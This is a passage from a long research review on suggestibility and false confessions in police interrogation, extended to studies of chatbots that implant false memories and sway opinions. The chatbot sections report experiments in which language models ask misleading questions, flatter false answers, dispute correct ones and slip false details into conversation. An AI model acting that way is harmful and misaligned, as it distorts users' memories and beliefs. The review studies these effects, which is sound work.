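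| Field studies: false confessors or others | 1.09 (0.75 to 1.43) | 1.28 (0.90 to 1.66) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen student who signed would be more suggestible than a randomly chosen student who refused about 59 times in 100. With the field estimate of 1.09, the figure is about 78 in 100. Compliance had no statistically significant effect in the experiments, but it had a larger effect than suggestibility in the field.

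The experimental estimate for suggestibility comes from four studies with 407 students in total, more than half of them in a single study. One of the four contributed two comparisons with opposite results (−0.25 and 0.71). Otgaar and colleagues could not include the experiment by Redlich and Goodman because it did not report the necessary scores. Rassin and Israëls list that experiment among the studies that found a link with suggestibility, so leaving it out may have lowered the estimate.

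The average difference of 0.12 for compliance is hard to reproduce. The two largest studies, with 196 and 219 students, had differences of 0.48 and 0.11. When the compliance results that Otgaar and colleagues list are weighted by number of students, the average is between 0.24 and 0.32. Compliance may therefore have mattered about as much as suggestibility in these experiments.

The results for internalised confessions fit the theory least well, because it predicts that suggestibility should matter most there and the estimate is exactly zero. But that estimate comes from two studies with opposite results (−0.42 and 0.42), and its interval is wide enough to include a medium effect in either direction, so it is more a lack of evidence than evidence against the theory.

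The field studies have larger effects but more serious problems. Nobody knows for certain that the "false confessors" were innocent. Guilty people who claim to have confessed falsely also have a reason to appear easily led, and the compliance questionnaire is easy to fake. Gudjonsson himself was an author of all five studies. The results also vary enormously. By the usual measure, about 99% of the variation between the field results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The individual comparisons suggest where it comes from:

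| False confessors compared with | Suggestibility (d) | Compliance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 suspects who denied any involvement throughout | 2.66 | not measured |
| 20 suspects who resisted police questioning | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 15 suspects who resisted police questioning | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| 38 offenders who were patients | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 104 other people referred for forensic assessment | 0.68 | 1.13 |
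| Icelandic prisoners who reported no false confession (213 for suggestibility, 298 for compliance) | 0 | 0.33 |

False confessors differ hugely from people known for standing up to the police, moderately from other people referred to psychologists, and little or not at all from ordinary prisoners. People who resisted interrogation are probably less suggestible than the average suspect, so comparing false confessors with them exaggerates how unusual false confessors are. Weighting each comparison by its sample size would give an average difference in suggestibility of about 0.64.

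The Icelandic study is the largest of the five and has the least selective comparison group. Its 58 false confessors averaged 9.0 on the suggestibility scale, compared with 9.4 for the other prisoners. However, suggestibility was associated with internalised false confessions, while compliance was associated with false confessions overall. The theory predicts this pattern, which suggests an effect in a minority of cases that does not show in the overall average. But the prisoners classified their own confessions, so the finding needs confirmation from cases with better evidence.

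Otgaar and colleagues write in their abstract that they "unequivocally" found a link between suggestibility and false confession. Their discussion is closer to the evidence. There they say that conclusions from the experiments call for "the utmost care" and that it is unknown whether the field confessions were true. Suggestible people are probably somewhat more likely to confess falsely, since most of the comparisons point that way and the people in the experiments were certainly innocent. How much more likely is still unclear, because the estimate depends heavily on whom researchers compare.

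### Youth, disability, mental illness and trauma

Kassin and colleagues review other personal risk factors besides suggestibility and compliance, and they regard youth as one of the best established. People under 21 make up a far larger share of proven false confessors than of the general population. In 1998, two Chicago boys aged 7 and 8 confessed to a murder they could not have committed. By 15 or 16, adolescents reason about as well as adults on simple tasks in calm conditions, but they do worse when emotional or under pressure. They also give more weight than adults do to immediate rewards, such as going home.

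Welner and colleagues dispute the statistics. In the American registry, the number of false confessors peaks at age 17, with 35 people, and declines through the twenties, much as offending does. Young people may simply have more contact with the police. They also cite an Icelandic survey in which people aged 20 to 24 were more likely to report a past false confession than those aged 14 to 16.

The objection is fair for the comparison with the general population. The survey is weaker evidence, because older people have had more years to confess. The rate per interrogation is a better measure. Gudjonsson told *The Psychologist* that in his surveys this rate was considerably higher among pupils still in compulsory education than among older students, although the police had questioned only 10% of the pupils, against 20% of the older students. Together with Redlich and Goodman's experiment, this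 finding strengthens the registries' evidence that youth is a risk factor.

Developmental conditions raise the risk of false confession in different ways. People with an intellectual disability often struggle to understand their rights and follow the questions. Those with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may blurt out something incriminating, or answer "don't know" so often that the police start to suspect them. Autistic people may misunderstand their rights because they have difficulty communicating. An expert who tested only suggestibility could therefore miss the risk in someone with ADHD whose main problem is impulsiveness.

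The evidence on mental illness is less clear. People with a history of mental health conditions are overrepresented in false confession cases, but many of the diagnoses were made after conviction, when the trial or prison could have affected the person's health. A study at an Icelandic police station avoided this problem by assessing suspects there, and found that those with more psychiatric symptoms were more likely to report a past false confession. Welner and colleagues say that people with psychosis are not overrepresented among confirmed cases, possibly because police tend not to interrogate someone who is visibly psychotic. In an American survey of 1,249 offenders with mental disorders, those with more symptoms reported more false confessions, but so did those with longer criminal histories, who had presumably had more chances to confess falsely.

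People with a history of trauma or other adversity tend to be more suggestible and compliant, and to report more false confessions. Kassin and colleagues suggest that trauma weakens a person's ability to cope with pressure. It may also make people react so strongly, or so little, to police questions that they appear to be lying. Most of this evidence is correlational, and people with such histories may also differ in how often the police question them and for what.

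Kassin and colleagues also cite Gudjonsson's *Psychological vulnerabilities during police interviews* (2010), which covers 34 disputed confession cases in Britain between 1989 and 2009. In these cases, courts overturned convictions that had rested mainly on a confession. The main problem in 24 of them was the suspect's mental vulnerability, and in 19 of those 24 the appeal court treated high suggestibility or compliance as the most important factor. Kassin and colleagues give this share as 82.6%, but 19 of 24 is 79.2%. Since 19 of 23 would be 82.6%, at least one of their numbers must be wrong.

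Either figure would be about four in five, but it shows which arguments succeeded in court, not necessarily why people confessed. The 1991 ruling in the case of Engin Raghip made it easier for defendants to use expert evidence about suggestibility and compliance, which gave lawyers in later appeals good reason to have their clients tested for both traits. In the same article, Gudjonsson describes vulnerabilities as potential risk factors, not "definitive markers" of an unreliable statement. A highly suggestible suspect can give a true confession, and most guilty ones presumably do.

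### Long questioning, false evidence and hints of leniency

Police methods also affect who confesses. The most influential American interrogation method, the Reid technique, begins with a confident accusation. The interrogator then rejects the suspect's denials, presents evidence and offers moral excuses for the crime. Finally, the suspect has to choose between two versions of events, such as cold-blooded murder or an accident, both of which are admissions of guilt.

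Long interrogation is one risk factor for false confession. American investigators estimate that an ordinary interrogation averages 1.6 hours. The researchers Drizin and Leo found an average of 16.3 hours in the 47 proven false confessions for which they could find the times. Welner and colleagues object that the 16.3 hours include time in custody as well as questioning, and that many suspects spend the breaks sitting quietly or asleep. They also cite a study of offenders with mental illness in which interrogations of six hours or more were as common for true confessions as for false ones.

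These objections weaken the comparison, and long questioning may well produce more confessions of both kinds. But time in custody could matter even when nobody is asking questions, because it keeps people from friends, family and sometimes sleep. In one version of the computer-crash experiment, participants who were kept awake all night were more likely to sign the next morning than those who had slept.

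The extreme case is the investigation of two disappearances in Iceland in the 1970s. Gudjonsson reports that the police questioned one suspect for 340 hours and held him in solitary confinement for 741 days. Another spent 241 days in solitary confinement and 120 hours in questioning. All six suspects confessed to involvement in crimes for which the police never found a body or any forensic evidence, and five came to distrust their memories so much that they believed for a month or longer that they were guilty. Individual differences are unlikely to explain much when nearly everyone responds this way.

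American police are also allowed to lie about evidence. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his father unconscious. A detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker, but his father was still in a coma. Tankleff confessed, and it took 18 years to clear him. In a recent meta-analysis of laboratory studies, Catlin and colleagues found that false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.9 compared with direct questions. If 20% of innocent people would confess when simply asked, about 42% would confess when presented with false evidence.

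Interrogators can also hint at leniency. American courts generally reject confessions that the police obtained by an explicit promise, but interrogators may play down the crime by saying, for example, that anyone with such a low salary would have been tempted to steal. Catlin and colleagues found that such remarks multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.6.

Russano and colleagues (2005) tested this in an experiment on cheating, which is deliberate, unlike an accidental key press. Students worked alongside a partner who was secretly part of the research team. In some pairs the partner asked for forbidden help, and most students gave it. The experimenter then accused everyone of cheating:

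| What the experimenter did | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused them only | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Offered a deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Played down the offence | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Did both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

The tactics made guilty people more likely to confess, which helps explain why the police use them, but they increased the confession rate by a larger proportion among the innocent. A confession was therefore much weaker evidence of guilt when both tactics were used than after a plain accusation.

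Innocence can put people at risk. In another mock-crime experiment, 81% of innocent participants gave up their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

### The person against the situation

Rassin and Israëls doubt that individual differences matter much, and they call the evidence for a link with personality "meagre". Ordinary students confess in large numbers, and in one experiment all 30 participants confessed to stealing money after seeing doctored video of themselves doing it. They argue that if nearly anyone will confess under the right conditions, it may be better to treat human susceptibility to social pressure as the main cause and look for circumstances that strengthen or weaken it. A court that focused on a defendant's personality might also give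 too little attention to what the police did.

They were right about the state of the evidence in 2014, but the studies that found no link were often too small to detect one. In a 2003 experiment, for example, the researchers reported no evidence that individual differences affected who confessed, yet the people who signed were more suggestible than those who didn't (d = 0.35), almost exactly the average difference that Otgaar and colleagues later calculated. Only 34 people took part and all but seven signed, so a difference of this size could easily have been due to chance.

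The influence of the person can be roughly compared with that of the situation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.33 means that each additional standard deviation of suggestibility multiplies the odds of signing by about 1.4. False evidence multiplies the odds by 2.9, and playing down the offence by 2.6. With the field estimate of 1.09, the multiplier for suggestibility would be 3.0, about the same as for false evidence.

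The real figure for suspects probably lies between the laboratory and field estimates. Otgaar and colleagues point out that laboratory studies may understate the role of personality, because healthy, critical students differ less in suggestibility than suspects do. Field studies probably overstate it because of their comparison groups. On this evidence, the situation matters more than suggestibility in most cases, but there is no single correct ratio because the effect of a trait depends on how much pressure people are under. In the computer-crash experiment, that effect could be anything from substantial to zero.

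### Whether the laboratory can be trusted

Welner and colleagues criticise the laboratory research. Of the 29 studies in the meta-analysis by Catlin and colleagues, 23 used students, and none involved a real suspect, investigator or crime. In one line of research, students who convinced a trainee police officer of their innocence won an extra cinema ticket. A murder suspect has a powerful reason not to confess, since a confession could lead to decades in prison. No experiment has shown that moral excuses lead innocent people to confess to a serious crime.

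They also argue that the best-known collection of real cases, the 125 that Drizin and Leo assembled, is unreliable because it mixes false confessions with false guilty pleas, partial admissions and cases in which someone else claimed to have heard a confession. They would prefer 30 cases of undisputed innocence to a larger sample that includes doubtful ones. This seems right for research on causes, since we can't learn why innocent people confess from a guilty person's confession.

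Their own evidence from real interrogations is less persuasive. In the survey of 249 prisoners they rely on, the length of the interrogation had no effect on whether someone confessed fully, while those who had intended to confess beforehand were far more likely to do so. But the survey covered confessions in general, most of which were presumably true. Guilty people who already intend to confess don't need much pressure, so we can learn little from their behaviour about innocent people who expect to go home.

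The low stakes in the laboratory are a limitation, but the pressure there is low too. Rassin and Israëls argue that the balance may be similar in a police station, where a suspect has more to lose but also faces far more pressure. They still consider it risky to apply laboratory results to real cases. The percentages should not carry over, but the direction of the effects might, particularly when the same tactics appear in real cases. Even Welner and colleagues accept that explicit promises of leniency and false claims about a failed lie-detector test have led innocent people to confess.

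The Reid technique uses moral excuses, but its teachers warn against suggesting a lighter punishment. Suspects may not notice the difference. In experiments by Luke and Alceste, people who read an interrogation with moral excuses expected a lighter sentence, although they did not think the detective had promised one.

Both sides have interests in the dispute. The firm that sells training in the Reid technique hosts the review by Welner and colleagues on its website, though the reviewers declare no conflicts of interest. Gudjonsson is a co-author of the review by Kassin and colleagues, which recommends reforms based partly on research with his own scales. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. The two reviews also agree on more than their tone suggests. Both attribute false confessions to a combination of the suspect, the interrogation and the circumstances of the case, and Welner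 and colleagues accept that suggestibility, compliance and intellectual disability raise the risk.

Recordings may provide better data. About 30 American states now require the police to film interrogations for at least some crimes, which will let researchers see how long the questioning lasted and what the officers said. To separate the effects of a suspect's traits from those of the interrogation, researchers would also need to measure suggestibility soon after the interview, before suspects had a reason to score high to help them dispute a confession.

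## Leading questions and false memories in chatbot conversations

A chatbot conversation leaves a complete written record, which researchers studying police interrogations have rarely had. Their findings apply only partly to chatbots, because a chatbot user is not in custody and chatbots tend to agree with people, whereas interrogators contradict them.

### How a chatbot conversation compares with an interrogation

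A conversation with a chatbot can be much like a police interrogation, which is a closed exchange between a person who is unsure and an officer who seems to know what happened. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together gets a fluent, confident answer and may hear no other opinion before taking them. The exchange is less closed than an interrogation, though, because the user can check the answer elsewhere at any time.

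According to the Gudjonsson and Clark model, people accept suggestions when they are uncertain, trust the questioner and feel that they ought to know the answer. Chatbot users are often uncertain and trusting, but someone who asks about medicines doesn't feel that they should already know the answer. Users are more likely to feel this way when the chatbot asks the questions, for example to fill in an insurance claim. If it asks a driver how fast the other car was going when it ran the red light, the driver may feel that they should have noticed the speed. A driver who then gives a speed also accepts the question's suggestion that the other car ran a red light.

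Interrogations and chatbot conversations can both involve repeated questions. When an officer repeats a question, the suspect learns that the earlier answer was unacceptable. In chatbot conversations, it is more often the user who keeps asking until the chatbot changes its answer. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) classifies sycophancy as a form of suggestibility in the model, and Heaton extracted a false confession from ChatGPT in 2026, but neither shows how suggestible the user is.

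Compliance should matter less with chatbots than in a police station, at least when people comply in order to escape. A chatbot can't detain anyone, and a user who disagrees with it faces no penalty and can close the window. Interrogations can also cause stress and lack of sleep, which may make people more open to suggestion in police interviews, according to *The Neuroscience of Face Processing and Identification in Eyewitnesses and Offenders*. Chatbot users may be stressed or tired too, but usually for other reasons.

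A machine can distort people's memories even if it puts less pressure on them than a person would. *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023) reports two experiments, with 120 people in total, in which a robot occasionally gave participants wrong information before a test of which words they recognised. The robot misled people as much as humans did, and 77% of the false words became false memories. Machines may mislead children even more than people do. *Look into my eyes* cites an experiment by Hsu and Teoh in which children's accounts were less accurate when an avatar (an animated character) asked misleading questions than when a human did. Text chatbots may have a weaker effect because they lack the physical or visible presence of robots and avatars.

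The biggest difference is that a detective presses an account on a suspect who at first denies it, while a sycophantic chatbot mostly strengthens what the user already believes. Suppose a woman suspects that a colleague deleted her files. An interrogator who wanted her to drop the idea would keep telling her she was mistaken, and her Shift score would be some guide to whether she would give in. A sycophantic chatbot would tell her the suspicion was reasonable and help her look for more evidence. The GSS doesn't measure how people respond to this kind of encouragement, because the examiner never praises a wrong answer. People who score low on Shift because they never back down may therefore still be quite easy to encourage.

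The parts of the model that concern uncertainty, trust and memory should therefore apply best to chatbots. People who are unsure and don't examine a chatbot's answers will probably tend to accept its false premises. If a premise concerns something they saw or read, they may later mistake it for their own memory. The effect of criticism should also apply when a chatbot disputes a user's answer, though most chatbots probably do this less than an examiner does. There is little reason to expect GSS scores to predict who is most affected by flattery.

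### A chatbot that questions witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, came closest to recreating a police interview. They showed 200 adults a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery at a shop. One of the researchers was Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who showed in the 1970s that the wording of a question can change what witnesses report. The team adapted her method and randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions:

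- no questioning
- an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading
- a scripted "police chatbot" that asked the same questions without comment
- a "police chatbot" running on the language model GPT-4 that asked the same questions and commented on the answers.

One misleading question was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. After a short break, participants answered another 25 questions about what they had seen, and answered them again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that participants accepted.

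| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who talked with the commenting chatbot accepted 1.8 of the five details on average. The 36.4% is therefore a share of details, although Chan and colleagues at one point describe it as a share of users. People who were not questioned accepted 10.8% of the details, so the chatbot added about 26 percentage points.

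The chatbot's comments seem to have mattered more than the chat format. Moving the questions from a survey to a scripted chatbot made no statistically reliable difference, but adding comments raised the figure from 26.8% to 36.4%. When one participant agreed that there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

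Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in people's confidence in their false memories, but their chatbot also contradicted people. When one participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one. This resembles the criticism in the GSS, except that it came straight after the answer, so the participant knew which one the chatbot had rejected. Because the same chatbot praised false answers and disputed correct ones, the experiment can't show which did more harm.

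People in the commenting condition accepted as many false details a week later as on the first day. But among people who were not questioned, acceptance nearly doubled over the week, which cut the difference between the two groups from about 26 points to 16. The memory test may be partly responsible for that increase. It asked everyone whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, for example, so even people who had not talked to a chatbot encountered false details on the first day.

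Chan and colleagues also report that average confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the commenting chatbot as without questioning (1.02 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1 for confidence, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros for people who had no false memories. The doubling therefore partly reflects the fact that more people had false memories with the chatbot.

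Some of the answers may not have been false memories in the strict sense either. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and any answer on the "yes" side counted as a false memory. If a police chatbot had told them that its records showed a tattoo, they could reasonably lean toward "yes" without remembering one.

### Who formed more false memories

In the same experiment, people formed more false memories if they were less familiar with chatbots, more familiar with AI technology in general, or more interested in crime investigations. Chan and colleagues suggest that people new to chatbots were less sceptical and that people interested in crime engaged more deeply with the false details. Age, gender, education, need for cognition and trust in the AI had no reliable effect, although Chan and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the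 first three would matter.

The analysis predicts how many false memories a person formed, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot's effect was larger for some people than for others. People interested in crime might have made just as many extra errors with the survey as with the chatbot. Chan and colleagues have therefore not shown that any of these characteristics moderates the chatbot's effect. They have published their data, so other researchers could run the test.

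The opposite results for chatbots and AI are also odd, since people who know a lot about one usually know something about the other. The coefficient was −0.65 for each step up in chatbot experience and 0.56 for each step up in AI experience, so the model predicts almost no change for a person who is one step higher on both. Opposite effects like these are often unstable when two closely related measures go into the same analysis. The result for interest in crime is weaker still, and would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for estimating 17 coefficients at once.

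Five details are also too few to measure each person's susceptibility well. Based on the average and spread of scores in the commenting condition, the count's reliability (on the scale of Cronbach's alpha) was only about 0.3, or somewhat higher if some details were much easier to accept than others. If one person accepted three details and another accepted one, the difference could easily have been luck. This makes real differences between people hard to detect, so finding no effect of age or education isn't strong evidence that they don't matter.

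### False details in ordinary conversation

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested a more common use of chatbots than interviewing witnesses, which is discussing something the user has read. Its 180 participants each read an article on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. The researchers then assigned 36 people to each of five conditions: no further activity, an honest AI summary, a misleading AI summary, a discussion with an honest chatbot, or a discussion with a misleading one. Afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article. Ten had, and five were false details.

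People who had talked with the misleading chatbot remembered the most false details and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary raised false memories only slightly, and Hedrih reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (2026) that this increase could have been due to chance. The test improves on the one with the robbery video by asking where a detail came from, so people who believed the chatbot but knew that the article hadn't mentioned the detail could answer correctly. The experiment doesn't show that conversation itself caused the difference, because a discussion may also take longer than a summary or mention a false detail more often.

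*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous blog post about the experiment, illustrates the chatbot's method with a discussion of shop security. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the user thought about the balance between security and privacy. A user who answers is thinking about privacy and may never question the rumour. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus says that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory. The leading questions in the GSS work similarly.

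The misleading chatbot also lowered people's confidence in their accurate memories. No such drop occurred after the robbery video. If the finding holds up, a chatbot may be able to cause temporary memory distrust, even in people who don't have it as a lasting trait.

There is very little evidence on individual differences. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had participants rate their familiarity with AI, memory and distrust of official information. The blog post reports that more educated people were slightly more susceptible, perhaps because they engaged more with the chatbot, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. Education had no reliable effect in the robbery experiment. Only 36 people talked with the misleading chatbot in the experiment described in the blog post, so its finding is at most something to test again.

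People can confuse sources even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember which work they produced with AI and which they produced alone. AI can also distort memory outside conversation. In another experiment by some of the same researchers, described by the MIT Media Lab, 200 people viewed photographs and later saw either the same images or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again.

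Warnings may not prevent this confusion. In the experiments with the robot, a single warning that its information might be wrong did not reduce false memories. Warnings about specific words made people more cautious overall, but the words still became false memories. Polczyk and colleagues had more success with a warning on the GSS, except for details that people already wrongly remembered as part of the story. Perhaps people remember a false detail but forget that it was doubtful. If so, a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would do little to help someone who has forgotten that the detail came from a chatbot.

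Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, studied what people do when they control the conversation. They showed 28 people a 36-second video of an apparent robbery and asked them to write a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen participants used the ordinary chatbot, while the other 15 used a version the researchers had instructed to follow a police interviewing protocol, with open questions such as "What color was the vehicle?" instead of "Was the vehicle red?" An hour after finishing their statements, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test.

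The groups differed in how well people could judge their own memory. Among people who used the protocol, those who felt they had a clear picture of the event remembered more of it (a correlation of 0.55). Zhou and colleagues found no such relationship among people who used the ordinary chatbot, but those who felt they had a clear picture were more likely to consider the chatbot's output accurate (0.66). Reading a polished statement may have made people feel they remembered the event well, or people with a clear picture may have had good reason to approve of a text that matched it. Both correlations are very uncertain because the groups were so small. The study also can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed people's memory, because everyone used it.

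People varied widely in what they asked the chatbot to do, which may be a more useful finding for research on individual differences. Some submitted a statement that the chatbot had written entirely, while others wrote everything themselves and asked it only to tidy the language. A false detail has more chances to enter the statement when the chatbot writes it, even if both people are equally suggestible. Researchers who measure only personality could mistake a difference in how people use the chatbot for a difference in susceptibility.

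### Chatbots that ask neutral questions

Chatbots can also improve memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested a chatbot that asks brief questions modelled on British police guidance. Their 90 participants witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third answered questions from the chatbot, a third answered questions from a person and the rest answered none. A week later, a human interviewed everyone in depth. The chatbot group recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for the group questioned by a person and 38 for the group that had not been questioned earlier. Accuracy was also higher in the two groups questioned early (89% and 90%, against 85%).

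People who were asked no questions had the fewest false memories in the robbery experiment, but they remembered the least in Dando and Adam's experiment. The questions probably explain most of this difference. Recalling an event soon afterwards strengthens the memory of it, but a misleading question can lead people to remember a mistake too. Dando and Adam also suggest that lower social pressure may make up for a chatbot's inability to build rapport. If so, not having a human interviewer could help some anxious witnesses, though the experiment did not test this.

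Experiments with children are also fairly encouraging. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 78 children aged 6 to 8 watch a video and answer questions, which were either written by ChatGPT and read out by a researcher or asked by an untrained interviewer. ChatGPT's questions led to less false information overall because there were fewer of them, but no less per question. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, children recalled events more accurately after a language model led the opening conversation meant to put them at ease.

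### The missing test

No published study appears to have given people the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale (GSS) or the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale and then measured how much a chatbot influenced them. The claim that these scales would identify susceptible chatbot users is therefore an inference from theory and from research on human questioners.

Some studies come close. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), on belief in AI predictions about people's own behaviour, included a short gullibility questionnaire in which participants rated statements such as "My friends think I'm easily fooled." But people who don't notice being fooled may rate themselves as hard to fool, and general gullibility differs from accepting what a question implies. Hein and colleagues gave the GSS without a human examiner but did not test whether the scores predicted anything else.

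In a direct test, a human examiner would first give participants the GSS and the compliance questionnaire. The GSS 2 would be the better version if the next stage involved a robbery video, because its story is about a boy's bicycle accident rather than a robbery. The online versions seem less suitable because their low Yield scores make it harder to tell people apart. Different researchers should run the next stage several weeks later. Participants should not learn the purpose of the GSS until the end, since anyone who knew its questions were misleading might be wary of the chatbot.

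The participants would then watch a video and answer a chatbot's questions. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of four versions:

- a chatbot that asks only neutral questions
- a chatbot that asks misleading questions without comment
- a chatbot that asks misleading questions and praises false answers
- a chatbot that asks misleading questions and disputes correct answers.

A human interviewer would ask a fifth group the misleading questions without comment. If suggestibility scores predicted errors with the human but not with the chatbot, the trait would depend on a person being present.

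If the theory applies to chatbots, Yield should predict errors with the chatbot that makes no comment, and Shift should predict errors with the one that disputes correct answers. Compliant people should go along with the chatbot during the conversation but return to their own account in an anonymous questionnaire afterwards. The theory makes no clear prediction about praise, so that condition would show whether people who are easily swayed by contradiction are also easily swayed by encouragement.

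People with a poor memory of the video would probably accept more false details whatever their personality, so the researchers would need to test and control for memory of parts of the video that the chatbot never mentioned. They should also ask where people learned each detail and have them retell the events a week later, as in tests of delayed suggestibility. The transcripts could show how people resist misleading questions. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* describes three ways of rejecting such a question on the GSS 2: saying "no", saying "don't know" or explaining what is wrong with the question. Someone who tells the chatbot that there was no car may be less likely to remember one later than someone who says "don't know".

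The study would have to be large. If the true correlation between Yield and acceptance of a chatbot's false details is 0.4, measurement error would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.27 with the face-to-face GSS and 15 false details instead of five. The researchers would need about 215 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that Yield matters more with the misleading chatbot than with the neutral one, and more if Yield is also related to errors in the neutral group. With the German online version and only five details, the observed correlation would be about 0.15, and each group would need about 730 people. Five groups of 215 would require more than 1,000 face-to-face tests, so a first study might compare only the neutral chatbot with one misleading version.

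In a second task, participants should ask the chatbot questions, as they would in ordinary use, and its answers should include some false details. If Yield predicted errors after the interview but not after this conversation, the GSS might help identify people at risk from chatbots that take witness statements or medical histories, but it would be of little use in the much more common case where the user asks the questions.

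## Which traits predict a change of opinion after talking with a chatbot

Nobody seems to have tested whether suggestibility scores predict how far a chatbot sways someone, but researchers have tested other traits, including trust in AI, personality, thinking style, intelligence and age. Most of this work concerns opinions rather than memories. It clearly shows that chatbots change people's minds on average, but it is much less clear which people they sway most.

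### The average effect and what personalisation adds

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

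Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether a model persuades better when it has information about the person it is talking to. In one version, the model received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, they trained the model, or a second model that chose among its possible replies, on data that also included nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

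Newer results on personalisation are mixed. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot. Average attitudes rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Giving the chatbot either the person's demographic details or their beliefs about the food's risks made no reliable difference, but giving it both added 0.19 points. This is weak evidence for personalisation, because the group that got both happened to start 0.16 points below the group with the generic chatbot and finished only about 0.04 points above it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, but that large studies have found targeting adds little to a strong generic prompt.

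Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalisation as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages. But the gain depends on whether different people need different arguments, not on how much they differ in overall susceptibility. Suppose that any competent argument moves Anna 20 points and Ben not at all. Personalisation would add nothing, even though Anna is far more susceptible. It helps only if one argument works on Anna and another works on Ben, so its small effect suggests that people rarely need very different arguments, or that models are bad at choosing them.

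### Trust and personality

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk with one of four language models once a week for four weeks. Each participant discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views and how strong they thought their original arguments were.

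Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change, and people with more trust reported more change. Agreeable people, extraverts and people with a higher need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) also reported more change. A statistical model that combined these traits with other information about the participants and their conversations explained about a third of the variation in reported change.

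Yet people's conviction hardly moved. Most of those who initially thought highly of their original arguments still did after four weeks. Carrillo and colleagues therefore treat reported change as a sense of having been influenced rather than a direct measure of lasting change. Agreeable people might say that a conversation changed their views to be polite to the researchers, not because the chatbot persuaded them. People who trust language models may also rate everything about a conversation more generously, and they did rate the chatbots as more human.

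The "only" in the title implies that chatbots can't persuade people without these traits, but the analysis shows just that people with more of them reported more change. If distrustful people moved 3 points and trusting people moved 9, trust would be a strong predictor, but the title would still be wrong because distrustful people changed their opinions too.

The study also had no control group that skipped the conversations or discussed an unrelated topic, so it can't show how much change the chatbots caused. Some participants might have changed their minds after a month of thinking and writing about climate change on their own. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four sessions, and people who dislike chatbots may have dropped out. Two kinds of statistical model gave similar results, but both used the same ratings, so their agreement doesn't solve these problems.

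*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) found that trust did not predict influence. The study measured changes of judgement instead of asking people about them. Its 130 Japanese participants, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83, considered two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the trolley will stop only if someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate, watched a video of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite view, and then judged again.

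About a third of participants reversed their judgement (32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma). Neither trust in AI's benefits nor distrust of its honesty predicted who did, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. In the switch dilemma, the results are compatible with anything from slightly lower to doubled odds of reversal for a person one standard deviation higher in trust.

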